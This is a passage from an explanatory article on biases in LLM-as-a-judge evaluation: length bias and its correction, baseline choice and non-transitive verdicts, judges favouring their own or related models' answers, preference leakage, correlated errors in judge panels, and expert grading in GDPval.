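After the correction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 29th place to ninth on the leaderboard. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model tuned with direct preference optimization, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and fell from second place to tenth. The biggest losses were among open preference-tuned models. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, though a model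 could also learn to write longer answers from training data in which people preferred them.

The corrected ranking also came closer to Chatbot Arena's. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The researchers' test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the increase could plausibly be due to chance. They also tried two simpler corrections. Dividing the win rate by a function of the lengths gave 0.96, and averaging separately over cases where the model's answer was longer and cases where it was shorter gave 0.95.

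Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much larger improvement on 20 models, from 0.81 to 0.95. However, they compared AlpacaEval with an Arena ranking that was itself adjusted for length and formatting. Rankings with similar corrections tend to agree, so this result is weaker evidence that the correction brings the judge closer to what voters actually chose.

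### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression fits a coefficient for each feature alongside a score for each model. The scores then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

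The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models together, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each model.

Length had the largest effect, and formatting had a much smaller one. When both were controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

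The two corrections have different justifications. AlpacaEval's judge is a substitute for people, so it is an error if the judge favors long answers more than people do, and agreement with human rankings is a fair test of the correction. Arena's voters are the people whose preferences are being measured. If they like long answers, style control removes something they really wanted, and the adjusted ranking measures something different from the original. Both rankings can be useful, but calling the adjusted one "substance" assumes that length and formatting add nothing of substance to an answer.

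### When a longer answer is a better one

Suppose preference tuning teaches a model to include the oven temperature and baking time that its predecessor left out of its recipes. The answers get longer and judges prefer them. Because the model wins more often when its answers are longer, the regression attributes part of the gain to length. Setting the length term to zero then removes part of a real improvement from the win rate.

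*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. In its experiments, length affected the verdicts through the amount of information. The paper proposes comparing answers of similar length. This is fairer, but it still doesn't reward a model for giving a longer answer when a question needs one.

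Soumik gave five judges 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other had been cut to about 40% of its length. The judges correctly chose the complete answer 88 to 100% of the time, so treating this preference as length bias and correcting for it would have made the measurement worse.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that a model affects the verdict both directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. Their regression estimates the direct effect alone, which requires the causal assumption that nothing missing from the regression affects both an answer's length and its chance of winning. Completeness affects both, but the regression doesn't account for it. The model term is the same for every answer, and the instruction term depends on how hard the instruction is for the baseline, so neither captures whether a particular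 answer was unusually thorough. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem on Arena, giving the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it sets out its reasoning step by step. They hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects.

The formula must also be roughly right at equal lengths. If nearly all of a model's answers are twice as long as the baseline's, the corrected win rate is an extrapolation, because there are hardly any equal-length comparisons to check the formula against.

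In the table of prompts, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 12 points higher when asked for detail than when asked to be concise, even after the correction. Such a gap can be hard to interpret, because the regression may have removed too little of the bias, or the detailed answers may have been better. A developer should therefore look at both the ordinary and the corrected win rates. If both rise after tuning, extra length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If only the ordinary one rises, somebody has to read the answers to find out whether the extra text is useful.

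### Do newer judges still prefer longer answers?

Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges and found almost no relationship between length and verdict. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge and below 0.005 for 17 of them. They suggested that sensitivity to length had fallen substantially since 2023, and recommended emphasizing it less when validating judges with standard side-by-side prompts.

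Soumik ran a more controlled test on five of the same judges. A model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Soumik used the same kind of score for pairs that presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists.

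| Judge | Length correlation, MT-Bench | Preference for the expanded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a length preference can be as large as 0.28. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore be due to chance, but those for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not. These two judges had almost no length correlation in the larger study.

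A correlation near zero doesn't rule out length bias, because it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. If the longer answers in a collection are slightly worse on average, a judge that favors longer answers can still produce a correlation of zero. Norman and colleagues attribute their measure to Dubois and colleagues, but Dubois and colleagues used a regression that also accounts for the model and the instruction.

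The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, even a judge that ignores length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. The judges saw the same pairs, so their chance errors should be similar, but it is still odd for all 21 correlations to be so close to zero. One possible cause is the way the analysis combined the two orders in which each pair appeared. If it reversed the length difference when the answers swapped places, but not the verdict, any real effect would cancel out. Checking the individual verdicts could confirm or refute this guess.

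Norman and colleagues warn against generalising their results from one prompt and one set of questions. Instructing the judge to reward thoroughness, for example, might produce a much stronger preference for length.

The most useful way to measure a judge's length bias is to compare its preference for longer answers with people's. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, tested three OpenAI models as judges of summaries and conversations, using many prompts. Every combination of model and prompt favoured longer answers more than people did, and the gap was larger for conversations. Judges that agreed more with people were no less biased towards length, so a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its length bias. These models are old now, and length bias seems to have shrunk or even disappeared in some judges but not in others,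 so developers have to test the judge they use.

Formatting may now be the bigger problem. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers prefer, but the gap is wide. Asking the judges for step-by-step analysis reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. Removing the formatting before judging would be more thorough, but it would hide any improvement in how clearly a model lays out its answers.

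### How the baseline can reorder the models

AlpacaEval ranks models by how well each does against the baseline, not by comparing them directly with each other. This works only if the judge's preferences are transitive, and even a careful judge's may not be. For example, a judge that prefers whichever of two answers is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and tone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

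| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone. No answer is best, and with A as the baseline, C would rank above B even though B beats C in a direct comparison.

Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when the models were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 21% to 23% regardless of the models, not much better than the 25% expected from random verdicts. Position bias affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. It also contributed to GPT-4 Turbo's cycles, but some occurred on instructions where swapping the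 order of the answers changed none of its verdicts.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) also found violations among newer judges of long answers, at rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, though it counted them differently. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that inconsistent verdicts are concentrated on close pairs, where people also disagree, and argues that even a well-calibrated judge will often produce them. If so, a cycle may simply mean that the answers are about equally good.

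The cycles largely averaged out over the 805 instructions. Among the 20 models that Xu and colleagues compared, no three beat one another in a circle on overall win rate. The sizes of the wins were less consistent. GPT-4 Turbo drew with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Small inconsistencies like this are enough to reorder models that are close together. The researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, producing 20 rankings. Only four models (20%) had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

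Xu and colleagues' solution was a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into scores. With length control, this raised the correlation with Arena's adjusted ranking from 0.950 to 0.964, a much smaller gain than length control had given. A tournament of 20 models takes 190 pairings instead of 19. They also describe a version with fewer pairings, which compares each new model only with models of similar strength, so adding a model to a list of 20 takes only five pairings.

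*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied which baselines work best, using 22 models, five judges and the 750 prompts of a newer version of ArenaHard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it compared the ranking from each baseline with the ranking from a full round robin. The best baseline, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B, put about five of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with about 21. Weak models also made poor baselines. The advantage of mid-ranked models was less clear against Arena's human ranking, but o3 again came last, with about 78 pairs in a different order compared with 48 for the best baseline.

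A very strong baseline is uninformative because nearly every model loses to it, and when two models both lose, an evaluator can't tell which was better. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. To detect that one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, an evaluator needs about 617 such prompts. That requires about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the baseline, and about 1,010 even with the most informative baseline. Both totals are larger than the number of prompts in ArenaHard or AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo was far ahead of every other model on AlpacaEval's leaderboard in March 2024, so it was probably a poor baseline for telling the others apart.

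Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. They recommend using a mid-ranked baseline for leaderboards, comparing every pair directly when there are three or fewer models, and using a natural baseline where one exists. In preference tuning, the natural baseline is the model before the latest round of training. Comparing the new model with it directly shows which one the judge prefers without assuming transitivity. After several rounds, comparing the newest version with the oldest is also useful, because each version can narrowly beat the one before it without the last being better than the first.

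## When a model judges its own answers

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline, so every comparison it judged included one of its own answers. This set-up risks self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own answer more than its quality warrants. Self-preference is hard to measure because when a model prefers its own answer, that answer may also be the better one.

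### Models that recognise their own summaries

The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, without naming the sources. They asked it to choose the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

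GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and all three models favoured their own work. One sign of this was that when two models each estimated the chance that their own summaries were better than the other's, the two figures added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own a 30% chance.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. In another test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name, but on the other the swap made no clear difference.

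These results suggest that self-recognition can cause self-preference, although Panickssery and colleagues did not consider the correlation to be proof. A model may also favour its own work without recognising it. For example, a model that favours short summaries will tend to write them and to choose them.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

A model that writes good answers should often prefer them. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four language models judge 8,000 blind comparisons of dictionary definitions, some from established dictionaries and some written by the same four models. They report a self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points. Without a control for the quality of the definitions, we can't tell from a figure like this how much of the preference was undeserved. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's models gave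 an average score of 79.9 to answers from their own family and 70.9 to other answers. The paper acknowledges that part of the difference may be because the OpenAI answers were better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the judge's average vote for itself minus the share of prompts on which its answer really is better. (A vote here is the probability that the judge gives to its own answer.) The bias then has two parts:

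bias = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of prompts on which the judge's answer is better, r is its average vote for itself on those prompts, and w is its average vote for itself on the others. The first part is unearned credit and the second is unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and votes for itself with probability 0.85 on those prompts and 0.4 on the others. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and its bias is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

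Even this formula can give a nonzero bias for a judge that has no preference for itself. A judge that tosses a coin gives each answer a vote of 0.5 on average. Its bias is then 0.20 if its own answers are better on 30% of the prompts, and −0.10 if they are better on 60%.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with answer keys to separate deserved self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. It found that much of capable models' self-preference was deserved, but that harmful self-preference persisted, particularly on questions the judge answered badly.

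### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. Suppose Llama gets a maths problem wrong and GPT-4o gets it right. The usual test measures how often Llama, as the judge, picks its own wrong solution over GPT-4o's correct one. The control replaces Llama's solution with another model's wrong solution and repeats the comparison. If Llama picks its own wrong solutions 40% of the time and other models' 36% of the time, only the difference of 4 percentage points is self-preference.

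They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and they attribute that share to uncertain judging. About half the findings lost statistical significance, with 28 of 54 combinations of judge and task staying significant in the main results. The wording of the paper's abstract suggests that the 89.6% describes the findings that survived, but in the introduction they attribute it to uncertainty, and in the conclusion they give the remainder as 10.4%.

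The 89.6% matches a simple average of the reductions over the 50 combinations that did not involve news summaries. Some of these reductions exceed 100% because the judge favored its own inferior answers less than another model's. Capping them at 100% lowers the average only to about 85%, so they don't change the conclusion. The reductions behind this average differ widely between judges.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer | Cases |
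|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 129 |
| Gemma 2 27B, maths | 42.7% | +1.4 points | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points | 324 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

Llama 3.1 8B's apparent bias on maths disappeared, but Qwen 2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Self-preference was generally more likely to persist in larger models.

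The control may remove more than "uncertain judging," because a judge can also be confidently wrong. If two models make the same mistake, each will tend to approve of the other's answer, and the control counts that approval as part of the baseline. Qwen 2.5 72B would have given about 43 of its 62 points to another model's wrong answer too, so the control doesn't count them as self-preference. They still raise Qwen's win rate against a rival that answered correctly. A more accurate judge would reduce that part of the error, but an equally weak judge from another company might not.

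Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably help. The 2025 study on deserved self-preference had found that long reasoning reduced the harmful kind. With the new control, Qwen 2.5 7B's excess fell from 10.3 to −4.8 points on MMLU when it reasoned first, but rose from 9.4 to 18.9 on maths. (The first maths figure comes from only 29 cases.)

### Open-ended tasks have no answer key for the control either

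The control requires knowing which answers were inferior. For maths, code and multiple choice, this can be determined from an answer key. For AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, Roytburg and colleagues used the majority verdict of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The kappas between these models were 0.60 to 0.68. For the news summaries, the researchers used labels from GPT-5, after checking its prompt against a small number of human judgments.

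The measured self-preference fell by 99% on maths but by only 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on truthfulness. Judges may be more partial to their own answers where taste matters, but the labelling models may also favour different styles from the judge. A judge that writes chatty answers and rates that style highly will choose them even when the three labelling models favour something drier. The researchers recommend that future studies use human labels.

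Two answers can also both lose to a third without being equally bad. This may explain the strange result for GPT-4 in the table. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries 47% of the vote, but gave losing summaries by newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, about 70%. The newer models' summaries were probably better, or at least closer to the kind GPT-4 tends to pick. The result is a reason to doubt the 2024 finding on summaries, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 was biased against its own summaries.

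### Do current models favour themselves?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All eight answered the same 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked the eight unlabelled answers to every question. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average.

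The bias persisted when the judges received no scoring criteria. Labelling the answers with the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places, so knowing who wrote an answer doesn't seem to be the main cause. In conversations with simulated patients, the bias was about half as large.

This method compares different judges' opinions of the same answer, so writing good answers doesn't by itself make a model look self-preferring, but uncertain judging can still affect the result. If the four best of the eight models rank all the answers perfectly and the four worst rank them at random, the best model puts its own answer first, while the other seven put it third on average because four of them are guessing. The worst model puts its own answer at 4.5 on average, while the others put it at 6.5. Every model then appears to favour itself, by an average of 1.14 places, although none has any self-preference.

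That is an extreme case, and models this capable are very unlikely to rank medical answers at random, so most of the 1.22 places probably has another cause. But Ansari and colleagues did not replace a judge's own answer with a similar one by another model, so they can't separate a judge's preference for its own work from beliefs that affect both its writing and its judging. For example, a model that is wrong about a drug may recommend it and then rank that answer highly.

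### Preference for related models

Using a different model as the judge may not be enough if both models come from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, but no judge saw its own answers. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and made 9,312 judgments in all.

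To test whether judges favor their own family, the researchers compared how much support the same family received from different judges. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others, can confuse bias with answer quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased (16 points) and the Yi judge unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's the worst. Across the four families, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

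| Family | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average win rate from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Unequal judging skill could also explain part of this pattern. A Yi judge that couldn't tell good answers from bad would give Yi about 50% of the wins, as the Yi judge did. Qwen had the best answers and its judge was the least affected by their order, so that judge may have been better at recognizing their quality. This explanation fits Gemma less well, because the other judges rated its answers below average but its own judge gave them more than half the wins. Guessing could only have raised them to 50%.

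Familiarity may be part of the cause. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They don't regard this as proof, because the same features could make a text both more predictable to the judge and more highly rated by it.

Only some judges favor models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied judges that scored medical answers against written criteria. Gemma judges overestimated other Gemma models, and the smallest Gemma overestimated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about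 following instructions, which are easier to verify.

### When the judge also supplied the training data

Many developers train a model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a relative of it then acts as the judge, it may favour the style the trained model learned. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the small models' answers.

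The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, each would win about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other model. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so leakage doesn't affect every pair.

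| Relation between teacher and judge, or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but it supplied preferences instead of answers | 5.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to preference tuning. In that experiment, the small models first learned from answers written by people. The large models then only chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained the small models on those choices with direct preference optimization. The score of 5.2% corresponds to a win rate of about 53% from one judge and 47% from the other.

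The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so leakage doesn't seem to require recognition. But a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help. The best correction estimated the bias from a separate set of examples and adjusted the scores for it, which reduced one measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

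A judge's preference for its own model family matters less when a developer compares a tuned model with its predecessor, because both answers come from the same family and the effect should mostly cancel out. Leakage does not cancel out if the judge also supplied the preferences for the latest round of training, since only the new model has learned from them. OpenAI avoided this problem with human judges by having new labellers evaluate InstructGPT. When the judge is a model, the equivalent is to use one that is unrelated to the model that supplied the training data.

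### Panels of judges

If each judge favours a different family, averaging several judges should dilute the bias. With one related judge on a panel of four, a preference of 8 points becomes 2 points in the average. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, tried a panel of three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its ranking of chat models had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4 alone, at less than a seventh of the cost. GPT-4 had placed another version of itself second, although Arena's voters placed it fourth. (The researchers worked at Cohere.)

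But a panel can only average out errors that its members don't share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 people provided the correct label for each question. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

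effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are reasonable readings. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers, it was equivalent to about two. There the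 best member scored 95.5% and the whole panel 92.7%, but a developer would need reliable labels to identify that member in advance.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model used its own answers as the key, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

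Choosing judges from different families therefore helps less with shared errors than with favouritism. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. Having a second model check the first one's verdicts can still be useful. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this on questions with misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority. For three of the four kinds of cue, a checker from another family corrected more errors than one from the same family, but the best checker varied with the kind of cue.

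In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the judges without human labels. They trained a small network to adjust how much each comparison changes a judge's Elo scores, using features such as how closely each answer resembles the one the judge would have written. The training pulls every judge towards the average of all the judges. Before the correction, the ten judges' scores for their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the scores the other judges gave those answers. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with people's rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

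The gain in agreement with people matters more than the narrower range, because judges trained to agree will do so whether or not they are right. Only the comparison with people could show that the consensus had improved. The researchers acknowledge that if most of the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the correction may reinforce it. The correction can also make an unusually good judge slightly worse by pulling it towards the others.

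## GDPval: experts comparing professional work

Judge models tend to share errors, so a developer who wants to know how good a model is at professional work may do better to ask professionals. OpenAI did this for GDPval, a test that compares models' deliverables (finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo) with those of experienced people. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, drew 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. They chose the computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.

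### Over an hour for each comparison

Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced, which took about seven hours on average. In one example from Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster (2026), a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a branded PDF manual for booking members' accommodation. An answer key could not cover everything that makes such a manual good.

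OpenAI hired additional experts to grade a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI collected three deliverables per task from each model and had three people grade each one against the human deliverable. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person nearly a working year at an hour each.

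The margin of error on a win rate near 50% is between about 2 points (if all 1,980 verdicts were independent) and nearly 7 points (if the nine verdicts on each task always matched).

The blinding was imperfect. Experts may have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts' opinions of AI writing could then have biased their grades in either direction.

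Experts judge the whole deliverable, including how it looks. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 often lost because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, its win rate rose by 5 points. This is a real improvement for anyone who has to send the file to a client, but the win rate alone doesn't show whether the analysis got better.

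Losses also vary in severity, and experts sometimes disagree about them. OpenAI asked other experts to review deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. They most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5 should have won.

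### How often the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by scoring each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and ½ for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two identical verdicts count as full agreement, a win and a tie as half, and a win and a loss as none. If three experts give a win, a win and a tie, the three pairs score 1, ½ and ½, an average of 67%. Averaged over the deliverables, agreement between experts was 70.8%. The half credit makes this measure more lenient than raw agreement.

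Two experts who chose wins, ties and losses at random, but at the same rates, would score at least 50% on agreement, so correcting for chance gives a kappa of at most 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable because the verdicts are ordered, but a weighted kappa would have accounted for the order. Professionals who spent an hour on each comparison thus agreed no better than InstructGPT's labellers, though the GDPval tasks were much harder to judge.

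OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. That is about 5 points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other, but agreement between experts isn't a strict ceiling for a grader. Suppose, ignoring ties, that 82% of experts would favour the same deliverable on every task. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, whereas a grader that always chose the majority's preference would agree with a randomly chosen expert 82% of the time. On the same assumption, OpenAI's grader matched the majority on about 74% of tasks, compared with 82% for a single expert, so the real gap is probably closer to 8 points than to 5.

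The grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. This could be partly because good deliverables are harder to tell apart from human ones, and experts also agreed less about those. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the grader came closest to matching the experts' agreement with one another on other companies' models, which included Claude, the strongest model in the test. Patwardhan and colleagues suspected self-preference. Lower agreement doesn't show whether the grader favored OpenAI's models or was too harsh on them, but comparing its win rate for GPT-5 with the experts' would.

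GDPval recommends human experts over the automated grader, which also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed internet access or a programming language other than Python.

### What disagreement does to a win rate

Under the same assumption of an 82% majority on every task, the win rate cannot exceed 82%. Even if most experts preferred the model's deliverable on every task, the other 18% of verdicts would go to the human.

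| Share of tasks on which most experts prefer the model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 66% |
| 100% | 82% |

Disagreement thus pulls win rates towards 50%. It doesn't change which side is ahead, as long as the minority verdicts fall equally on both sides. A win rate of 74% would mean that most experts preferred the model on about 87% of the tasks. (The pull is weaker for poor models, since experts agreed most about those.)

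This should be corrected for only if the disagreement came from error rather than taste. If the minority had misread a spreadsheet, 74% understates how often the model did better work, but if they wanted a different kind of report, 74% is the right number. Patwardhan and colleagues collected written reasons for every ranking, which could in principle separate the two cases, but they used them to classify the models' faults instead.

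### Results from experts and from judge models

In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables won or tied in 47.6% of the experts' comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues' poster reports that the top model had reached roughly 74% and that several others had passed 50%, also in experts' pairwise comparisons. Models have improved since then, so these figures are probably too low for the best current ones.

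Both figures count a tie as a full win. In the example with 110 wins, 30 ties and 60 losses, that would give 70% instead of 62.5%. Two equally good competitors would each score 55% if 10% of their comparisons were ties, so the 50% line that the poster calls parity is a little too easy to reach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that GDPval's public leaderboard reports both outright wins and wins plus ties.

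Other recent results on the same 220 tasks come from judge models. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) used a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to check the work of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon against written criteria. Gemini's deliverables met 88.1% of the criteria, by weight. This score can't be compared with the 74% because it measures criteria met and involved no human deliverables.

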